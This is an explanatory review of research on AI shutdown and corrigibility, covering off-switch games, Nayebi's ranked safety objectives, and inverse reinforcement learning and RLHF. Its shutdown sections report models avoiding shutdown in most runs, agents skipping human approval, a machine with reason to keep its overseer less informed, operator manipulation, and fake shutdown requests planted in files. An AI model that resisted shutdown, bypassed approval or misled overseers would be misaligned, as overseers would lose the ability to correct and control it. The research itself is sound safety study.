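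Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later defined what such a machine would have to achieve. They call a machine *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. It always shuts down when told to. It ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, given what the human knows. And it acts so that shutting it down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline, which stops it from making itself indispensable. They prove that such a machine leaves the human at least as well off, on average, as the baseline. Because the conditions are about the machine's behavior, the proof holds whatever the machine believes.

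It is hard to build a machine that behaves this way. Carey and Everitt proposed an algorithm, but it requires the machine to have workable notions of when a human is vigilant and when an action is cautious, and these depend on human values. Among the earlier methods they reviewed, an improved form of indifference called causal indifference gives the machine reason to prepare for a shutdown and to avoid building machines that disobey, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. They concluded that no algorithm had yet made a system accept correction across a plausible range of toy examples.

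A more recent approach does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate utilities and proves that they are enough for corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. The utilities are ranked, so no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. The machine no longer needs a correct prior over what people want, but it still needs a world model. In this framework, the off switch counts as working if the machine ends up off after waiting for the human and then receiving an order to shut down. A machine that wrongly predicts the result of that sequence could preserve a switch that no longer works.

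## Deference when the human knows less than the machine

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Real overseers often know less. For example, someone who approves a coding agent's work has seldom read every file the agent has read. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cover this. The machine can still act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or stop it, but each player sees only part of the situation. Both players know the true probabilities and payoffs, both want the same outcome, and the human chooses rationally given what she sees. Even so, the best joint plan sometimes has the machine proceed without waiting for her decision.

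### The file-deletion example

A human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the machine knows which it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

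| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so she stops the machine. On version 2.0, approving is worth 2 on average, so she lets it go ahead. Averaged over both versions, always waiting is worth 1.

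The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human's approval only when it has modern code. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1, an average of 1. With modern code, the human stops the machine on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 7/4, the highest the pair can reach without exchanging messages. Asking about legacy code would lower the average, because the human would block it on 1.0, where it works, and approve it on 2.0, where it fails.

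If the machine could tell her which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations. The average would rise to 2, and the machine could always wait.

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations *redundant* if they add nothing about the state of the world to what the other player has seen. They prove that if the machine's observations are redundant, there is an optimal plan in which the machine always waits. If the human's are redundant, there is an optimal plan in which the machine never waits. Both results hold even if the better-informed player doesn't know everything about the state. The original off-switch game is a special case in which the machine's observations are redundant.

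### Why more information can mean less waiting

This rule suggests that a machine would defer more if the human learned more or the machine knew less. Garber and colleagues show that either change can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B, all with equal probability:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
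| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The machine then does best by always waiting for her decision, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, she can also approve on 1.1, where type B code gains more than type A code loses. But she would then misjudge type A code, wrongly blocking it on 1.0 and wrongly approving it on 1.1. The machine therefore defers less, running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

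In the other example, a machine fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. Its help always benefits a novice, but it benefits an expert only if there are many bugs. A machine that can distinguish few, some and many bugs waits for approval unless there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

Limited communication can also backfire. Garber and colleagues describe games in which giving the machine one more possible message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the human does not consider why the machine is asking, giving her more information can even lower the payoff, so the machine has a reason to keep her less informed.

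These results assume a single round and no penalty for having the human answer. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice. In their examples, bypassing the human produces more of what both players want, so it does no harm if the payoffs are right. But they caution that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about.

To see what such an omission could do in the file-deletion table, suppose legacy code on version 2.0 wipes the disk, for a payoff of −21, but the machine's model still assigns it −1. The machine runs legacy code without asking, and the average payoff falls from 1.75 to −3.25. If it always waited, a human who knew about the danger would refuse on both versions, and the average would be 0. The loss grows in proportion to the error, and the human has no chance to limit it.

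### Ranking deference above everything else

Aran Nayebi's design, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the machine wait whatever it believes about people's preferences. It gives the machine five objectives, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The machine scores +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
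3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing how achievable a range of other goals are, compared with doing nothing.
5. **The task.** It scores whatever the task is worth, up to a fixed limit.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Under the single-round theorem, if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, sends only true messages and has minimal impact, and pursues the task only once these conditions are met. It waits because replacing "act" with "wait" raises the first score from −1 to +1, and the weights ensure that no loss on the other objectives can outweigh this gain.

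If a sign error like the one in Carey's example affected only the task score, it could not make this machine act without permission. The awkward effects of information also disappear, because the machine waits no matter what either player sees. In the file-deletion game, always waiting reduces the average payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the machine cannot communicate. But Nayebi's machine can send true messages, so it could tell the human the type of code, which would let the human raise the average to 2.

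Deference does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything, including an action worth −2 when stopping would be worth −1. To show that the machine benefits people, Nayebi assumes a *vigilant* human, who stops any action that, given what she has seen, is worse in expectation than shutting down. An overseer with a false picture of the world may not meet this condition.

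### What the error bound takes as given

A real machine would have to learn these objectives, and would learn them imperfectly. For one round, the paper proves that the probability of a violation is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

Here ε_model is the error in the learned total score, and ε_ctrl is how far the machine's plan falls short of the best one. The Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. The bound shrinks to zero as the errors do, so the degradation is graceful.

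But ε_model is the largest error over every possible history. The paper's abstract describes the objectives as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is a much weaker condition. A learned score with a tiny average error could still be badly wrong in one rare situation, and the theorem would then guarantee very little.

Over T rounds, the bound also includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

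where γ is the discount factor. The factor grows because a machine that maximises discounted reward loses little by being careless in later rounds, so a nearly optimal plan can still contain late violations.

The theorem also needs γ to be small enough that no future gain can justify a violation now. Each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible size of one round's reward. According to the paper's appendix, raising the weights can achieve this only for γ up to 1/3, and capping rewards could allow higher values. The ranking tightens the limit to γ < 1/9. Three objectives rank above low impact, so the largest reward is more than four times the low-impact weight, while the low-impact margin is at most that weight. With γ = 0.1, the factor for ten rounds is about 1.1 billion. If capping rewards made γ = 0.99 possible, the factor would still be about 2.3 million for 1,000 rounds.

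With a weak bound, the theorem gives little assurance over long tasks, but this does not mean that the machine would fail. The multi-round guarantee of benefit to people is even weaker. It applies only if the task's expected value in every round is at least the maximum possible value, and in that case it allows no error.

The guarantees also depend on the machine's world model, because the machine calculates the penalties for changing access to the off switch, and for its impact, from its beliefs about the current state and its predictions of what will happen next. Suppose it proposes to reroute a cable without realising that the switch uses it. It predicts no change in access to the switch, so it receives no penalty for one. If the human doesn't know that the switch uses the cable either, she may approve. The proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch, but the action she approves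 comes after the wait and can disable it.

The original test of whether the switch works has a more basic flaw, which is that every switch passes it. The test checks whether an order to shut down leads to a "shutdown state", but its definition of shutdown states includes whatever follows such an order. The revised version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, fixes this by recording separately whether the machine is on or off. It also compares each action with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing, whereas the original version assumed that the world would not change in that case.

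The revised paper argues that these penalties would discourage a machine from proposing a flawed sensor, because the environment, rather than the machine's policy, determines the comparison. It suggests that separate monitors could estimate what would happen without the machine. This would help if the monitors did not share the machine's errors, but the calculation still starts from the machine's beliefs about the current state. The paper says its results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

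Outside checks have limits too. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but it requires simulating the agent and its environment. The verifier in the proof classifies an agent as safe if its estimated failure rate is below a quarter, so an agent that failed in a tenth of runs would usually pass.

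### Shutdown in which circumstances?

A machine that always waits gives up value in cases like the file-deletion game. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the need for shutdown depends on the circumstances. The paper defines the problem as designing machines that, in specified circumstances, shut down when asked and do not try to prevent the request, but otherwise pursue their goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those in which the machine's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. So evidence that a machine sometimes keeps working on a harmless task after being asked to stop does not show that it would resist shutdown when its actions would lead to such a catastrophe.

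Thorstad also distinguishes what a machine prefers before a request from what it prefers after one. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that expects better results from staying on will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad replies that an urgent request is evidence that staying on could be disastrous, so the request should change what the machine expects. Anyone who thinks the machine would still resist must argue that it will badly misunderstand what people want or largely not care.

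A wrong model can produce that confusion. Carey's machine with the sign error learned nothing from an order to stop, because it had no hypothesis under which stopping was right. The results on redundant observations add another difficulty. If a machine believes, even falsely, that it knows everything the human knows, it learns nothing new about the danger from her request and treats the request as a mistake.

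Limiting deference to dangerous circumstances also requires someone to recognise them. If the machine does this, whether the safeguard applies depends on its world model, which may be wrong. This is a reason to accept some unnecessary waiting, though Thorstad warns about the drawback, or "safety tax". One proposed training method makes machines indifferent to how long they run, so they have no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to run for longer when that would let them do more good.

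### How models respond to shutdown requests

Thorstad discusses an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which models solving maths problems learned that a script would soon shut them down. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut this rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that a later study of three leading models eliminated the behaviour by telling the models how to comply.

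*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a shutdown request partway through records of coding tasks and observing what the model did next. The study used 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). Each task was tested with six kinds of request at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

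The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The effect of timing depended on the kind of task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, where models more often said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen 3.8 27B's non-compliance fell from 21.6% at the start to 2.9% at the end, mainly because it became less likely to call the request suspicious. On SWE-chat, timing made little difference.

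Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without the signature check, and others in which they planted a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its work. These are the Terminal-Bench results:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
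| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check the source, models trade one failure for the other. The trade-off may be milder than it appears in the table. All the planted requests used the same wording, which presented them as an emergency halt from a human overseer, and models disobeyed the genuine version of that request only 3.1% of the time. Most models could therefore distinguish planted requests from genuine ones to some degree.

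These trials test one kind of wrong belief, about who is giving the order, and the signature protocol seems to correct much of it. Other failures have different causes. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. In another case, Kimi received a warning that it had nearly used up its token budget, along with an order to stop, and treated this as a reason to finish quickly.

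The tests reveal much less about a model that knows who is asking but falsely believes that stopping would do harm or that the operator has missed something. They also measure only how a model responds after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The tests also don't cover goals a model might have acquired in training, since the only goals involved are the tasks in the records.

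The tests could also miss rare failures. Four models complied in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat trials, but even if the trials were independent, this result would be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.1%, and they were not independent because they came from only 50 sessions. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, although outside AI judges found the SWE-chat trials about as hard to identify as ordinary use. To test deference under a wrong world model more directly, researchers could give the AI a false belief about the stakes, or about what the operator has seen, and then have a verified operator tell it to stop.

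## Inferring what people want from what they do

The robot in the off-switch game learns about people from the orders they give. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses everything else people do, which provides much more evidence. It starts with someone's behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy.

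A machine that only has to copy a driver can use a wrong reward function, as long as that function produces good driving. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what someone wants, which requires the correct reward function. The argument that a machine will be safe because it has learned people's preferences relies on this second, harder use.

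### From behaviour to reward

The learner starts with a world model and a record of what a person did in each situation. It also needs a human model, which gives the probability of each action for any reward function the person might have. The learner then picks the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable, or, if it is Bayesian, updates a prior over reward functions.

Most researchers use one of three human models. The simplest is *optimality*, in which the person always takes a best action. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the person takes better actions more often. The probability of an action a is proportional to

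exp(β × Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the discounted reward the person can expect after taking a and acting as well as possible from then on. The number β, which the literature calls the temperature, sets how consistent the person is. With β = 1, someone choosing between two options picks the one worth 2 more about 88% of the time.

Under *maximum causal entropy*, the person seeks reward but also prefers to act as randomly as possible, so they favour plans that leave room for mistakes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. An optimal traveller takes the faster route, but a maximum-entropy traveller may take the direct train, because the faster route goes badly if they miss a connection. A softmax rule of this kind is still the common starting point for inverse reinforcement learning and for dynamic discrete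 choice, the corresponding field in economics, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

### One wrong number

Suppose a person can choose between a prize worth 6 to them now and one that will be worth 10 to them in five steps. They discount by a factor of 0.9 per step, so when they choose, the later prize is worth only 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, and they take the earlier one.

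A learner observes this choice. It has the correct value of 6 for the first prize, but it assumes that people discount at 0.99. On that assumption, the later prize keeps 95% of its worth over five steps, so the learner infers that it is worth at most 6/0.951, or about 6.3. If the learner can later give the person either that prize or something worth 7, both immediately, it will wrongly choose the option worth 7.

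Seeing the same choice repeated does not help the learner. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take the prize worth 6 about 52.4% of the time. The learner matches this percentage exactly by inferring that the later prize is worth 6.2, so checking the fit does not reveal the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when the assumed human model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own. Varying the delay would expose this particular mistake. With a delay of one step, the person would choose the later prize about 95% of the time, while the learner would predict 54%.

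In this example, smaller errors do less harm. A learner that assumed 0.91 would put the later prize at no more than 9.6, which is nearly right. Two sets of theorems address whether this holds in general, and they seem to contradict each other.

### A bound that shrinks with the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any record of actions from a continuous range, such as how far someone presses a pedal, and any assumed human model, they construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, yet the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person is strongly drawn to the exact pedal positions in the record, but only within bands too narrow to affect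 their overall behaviour. The assumed model omits this pull, so the learner treats those positions as evidence about reward.

Such a person would almost never produce that record, because a very narrow band has little probability even if it contains the single likeliest position. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the construction unlikely to matter in practice. Their main result concerns the average over the records a person would really produce. Let θ* be the true parameters of the reward function, θ̃ the ones the learner infers, and D the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the human model would predict from the true reward. Then

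E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the human model gets worse, but improving the model tightens it more slowly than it might seem. The left side of the bound is a squared distance, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the model's divergence to a quarter.

The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once a change in the reward has made an action less attractive, more of the same change must not make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid where this condition fails. Moving up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

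Even where the condition holds, c may be small. For a single choice between two options, with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If the learner considers preferences strong enough that a person would pick the same option 90% of the time, 2/c is about 22. At 99%, 2/c is about 200. It rises because a person who nearly always picks the same option reveals little about how strongly they prefer it.

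Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. If the true and assumed discounts are γ* and γ̃, there are |A| actions and no reward is larger than R, then D is at most

2|A|R × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

With the numbers from the prize example, the formula allows a divergence of up to 3,600, while the actual divergence for that choice is about 1.2. The formula shows that the divergence goes to zero as the discount error does, but it is far too loose to certify a particular system.

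Their experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal with an unknown reward or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, when their behavior differed only slightly from the assumed model, the errors in the inferred reward were also small. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the learner had to infer the position of a landing pad by watching simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning.

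In a test with human data, ten people played a simplified Lunar Lander. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the group, then tried human models that blended near-optimal play with this imitation. The closer a model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner located the landing pad.

These tests favoured the method in two ways. The learner had to find only one unknown number, within a known range. The human models also improved by moving straight towards the policy that generated the data, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias but misses another may not get steadily closer to the truth.

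### Why a tiny error can reverse the answer

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It measures how differently two reward functions rank policies, with a distance of 0 if the rankings are identical, about 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that allows an error of 0.5 is worth very little.

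They prove that if the assumed discount differs at all from the true one, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference. The same is true of any error in the transition function, the part of the world model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action. The theorems cover all three standard human models and most others that anyone is likely to propose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount would lead to a nearly correct ranking, but their later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed.

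A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a reward function with its signs reversed. Suppose a person can walk away with nothing, or pay 97 now and receive 100 one step later. Their discount factor is 0.98, so the deal is worth −97 + 98 = 1 to them. The learner assumes a factor of 0.96 and can infer from how often the person accepts that the deal is worth 1. One explanation is that the person *gains* 97 on the first step and *loses* 100 on the second, since 97 − 96 = 1. This is the true reward function with both signs reversed. At the person's real discount factor, it values the deal at 97 − 98 = −1, so it wrongly ranks walking away above accepting. The learner could also infer rewards of −95 and +100, which fit the behaviour equally well and are much closer to the truth, but the behaviour gives it no reason to prefer them.

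If the machine only repeated this task and planned with the same wrong discount, the two mistakes would cancel and it would accept the deal, as the person does. The mistakes become a problem when the machine uses the inferred reward with a different discount or in a new setting.

The smaller the discount error, the larger the rewards needed for a reversal. If the learner assumed 0.979, the false explanation would have to be a gain of 1,959 followed by a loss of 2,000. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors because it allows arbitrarily large rewards that nearly cancel. If the designer could rule out rewards larger than 100 in size, a discount error of 0.001 would change the value of this deal by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the possible reward functions to get around their results, but warn that the true one has to remain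 among them, which is the realizability assumption applied to preferences.

Skalse and Abate use a slippery floor as their example for the transition function. A step to the right may go straight or drift diagonally up or down, each with probability one third. Suppose someone dislikes moving straight right (a reward of −1) but enjoys each diagonal drift (+2). A step to the right is worth 1 to them on average, so they often take it. A learner that believes the floor is dry concludes that they like moving straight right. Few people have such preferences, but the learner cannot rule them out from behaviour alone.

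A wrong temperature, by contrast, is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards, as in the obedience experiments of Milli and colleagues. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this holds only if the rescaled reward stays within any size limit the learner imposes.

The 2023 paper also shows that, if the discount and the world model are right, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds a reward function with the correct best policies whenever the person takes every action occasionally and the best action more often than any other. The person's mistakes can follow any pattern within those limits, whereas a learner that assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance. The Boltzmann learner still cannot tolerate systematic errors, where the person's usual choice in some situation is not the best one for them.

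### How both results can be true

The theorems do not contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out the situation that Skalse and Abate use. In the example of the deal, the learner can add 96 to the first reward and subtract 100 from the second without changing any prediction. The log-probability of the behaviour is therefore flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which they call a strong assumption, and they treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate this assumption.

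The two teams also measure error differently. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, a tiny error in the human model can make the learner infer a slight preference for coffee. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error because the parameters have hardly changed, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible because the ranking has reversed. Hong and colleagues' measure is more sensible for a machine that makes drinks. But they acknowledge that a new environment can magnify small disagreements between reward functions, so they don't try to bound the harm from acting on the inferred reward. Their measure can also be too strict, since it treats a reward function and its double as far apart even though both lead to the same behaviour.

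Hong and colleagues average over the records a person might produce, while Skalse and Abate look for the worst-case reward function the person might have. Averaging over records removes bad luck in sampling, but not the chance that the method handles this particular person's preferences badly. Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version, whose guarantee has to hold only for a set of likely reward functions, but anyone using it would have to justify the choice of that set.

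### What a practitioner could check

An engineer can check some of these assumptions without knowing anything about real people, because they concern only the assumed human model. The engineer can test whether different reward functions predict the same behaviour, and can calculate the curvature c. Hong and colleagues also state their condition for the real person, but with unlimited data it only needs to hold for the assumed model. This is because the inferred parameters predict the behaviour at least as well as the true ones, and better by at most D, so the curvature limits how far apart the two sets of parameters can be.

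Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how fast people discount vary widely, so the engineer can also repeat the inference with several plausible discounts. In the prize example, the upper limit on the later prize is 10.2 with a discount of 0.9, 7.8 with 0.95 and 6.3 with 0.99. If a decision depends on which discount is right, the engineer knows to collect choices with different delays.

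The divergence D is much harder to measure, because it compares the person with the model at the *true* reward, which nobody knows. Testing predictions on new data measures the fit at the inferred reward, and the learner with the 6.2 prize would pass that test. It is also impossible to confirm from behaviour alone that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions don't hold could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

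### Options the person never had

A human model also includes a list of what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

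Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava. The robot's list of possible routes differed from the person's real options in one of five ways, with 24 trials of each. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list, so negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

| Robot's list compared with the person's real options | Could the person take the best route? | Average regret |
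|---|---|---|
| Some options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in all five cases, so the wrong list usually made no difference to the robot's route. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, the largest being 24.7. In one example, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the slightly better one. The robot's list left out the worse route and included several shorter, safer ones that the person could not take. The person's choice was therefore the worst on the robot's list, and the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes and lava.

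If someone does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can tell that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots long lists, because the worst errors arose when real options were missing. But if a list includes everything the person can do, plus some things they can't, the robot will never get that warning. The peanut robot had such a list, and it inferred the opposite of the truth because the shopper really had only one option.

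### The price of assuming noisy rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases in one framework by simulating people who were, for example, short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or convinced that they controlled random events. The learner started by assigning equal probability to each possible reward function and updated on the simulated people's behavior. When it modeled them as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up assigning less probability to the true reward function than it had at the start, which is worse than making no inference.

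A rough model of the right bias often avoided this. Learners that modeled a person as short-sighted, but misjudged how short-sighted, still did much better than learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In the main experiments, the learner had only 64 possible reward functions, and none contained huge rewards that nearly cancelled, so the result does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about discounts. It supports the idea that restricting the possible reward functions helps, at least when the true reward function is among them.

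Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the learner has the right model of the bias. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the learner did barely better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would merge or swerve off the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and the learner recovered about half of the available information. All of the people in these experiments were simulated. The researchers explain that measuring accuracy with real people would require knowing their true reward functions, and that finding these out would itself require a human model.

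### Why the data cannot supply the human model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer both the human model and the preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. This remains true even if the learner knows the environment perfectly and can predict everything the person will do.

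Scientists often deal with this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that the simplest explanations include absurd ones. Someone who buys coffee every morning might have no preferences and just follow a fixed routine. They might want nothing except to do, at each moment, exactly what they do. Or they might want to do the opposite and fail every time. Describing any of these explanations takes little more than describing the behaviour. A realistic account, in which the person likes coffee but is forgetful and sometimes gives in to temptation, also has to specify the person's preferences and biases, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex.

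Their second finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a person's true preferences to their exact opposite. Reversing both parts of the realistic account, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, lengthens the description only by the few symbols needed to reverse the signs. More observation doesn't help either, since both accounts predict the same actions.

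The simplicity results are partly informal. They depend on the programming language used to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on a "reasonable" one that nobody has defined precisely. They also do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People do it constantly and often agree about who is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour. A designer has to build in some of these assumptions, because they cannot come from the observations alone.

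### Attempts to get round the problem

Some recent work assumes less about the person whose preferences are being inferred. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies inference from someone who is still learning how to get what they want. Most earlier methods assume that the person's policy stays fixed, so they can mistake a beginner's errors for preferences. The new method drops this assumption and does not require the person to be noisily optimal.

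The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can transfer to new settings, even if it is not fully determined, when the person is observed in environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. This reduces the ambiguity that made the reversed deal possible, but it doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, since a person with both preferences and planning reversed behaves the same in every environment as a person with neither reversed.

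*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an inferred reward can transfer about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour, even if the human model is slightly wrong. The proof requires that, under the assumed model, some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour exactly. Skalse and Abate had shown that, for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, essentially the same condition describes every error the method can tolerate. The newer result therefore covers errors that were already known to be mild. It does not apply to people who never vary their choices.

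*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to predict reward directly from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the reward is already known. With enough examples, the system could learn that people in a certain game tend to crash short of the landing pad, without anyone having to describe the bias. The known rewards supply the outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. But researchers mostly know the reward when they have set it themselves, as in a game with points. The method then depends on people having the same biases when they pursue their own goals as when they pursue assigned ones. Someone who plays carefully for points may still save too little for retirement, and a system trained on the game could infer that they don't much care about being poor in old age.

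## Reward models trained on raters who misjudge what happened

Everyday behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what people want, so chatbot developers usually ask people more directly, by having them choose the better of two responses. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns these choices into a reward function and trains a system to score well on it. Developers have used RLHF or close variants to tune ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude, according to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

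### From comparisons to a trained system

The system produces two responses to the same request, or two attempts at the same task, and a rater judges which is better. The developer collects many such comparisons.

The developer then needs a human model to connect the choices to what raters want. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the two results are worth r_A and r_B to the rater, the probability that the rater picks A is

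1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Under Boltzmann rationality, a rater comparing two equal results has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the better result is 73% when the gap between them is 1 and 95% when the gap is 3.

Next, the developer trains a *reward model*, typically a language model adapted to output a single number, to predict the recorded choices from the differences between its scores. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the system to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly. Developers usually limit how far the system can move from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable as responses differ more from those it was trained on.

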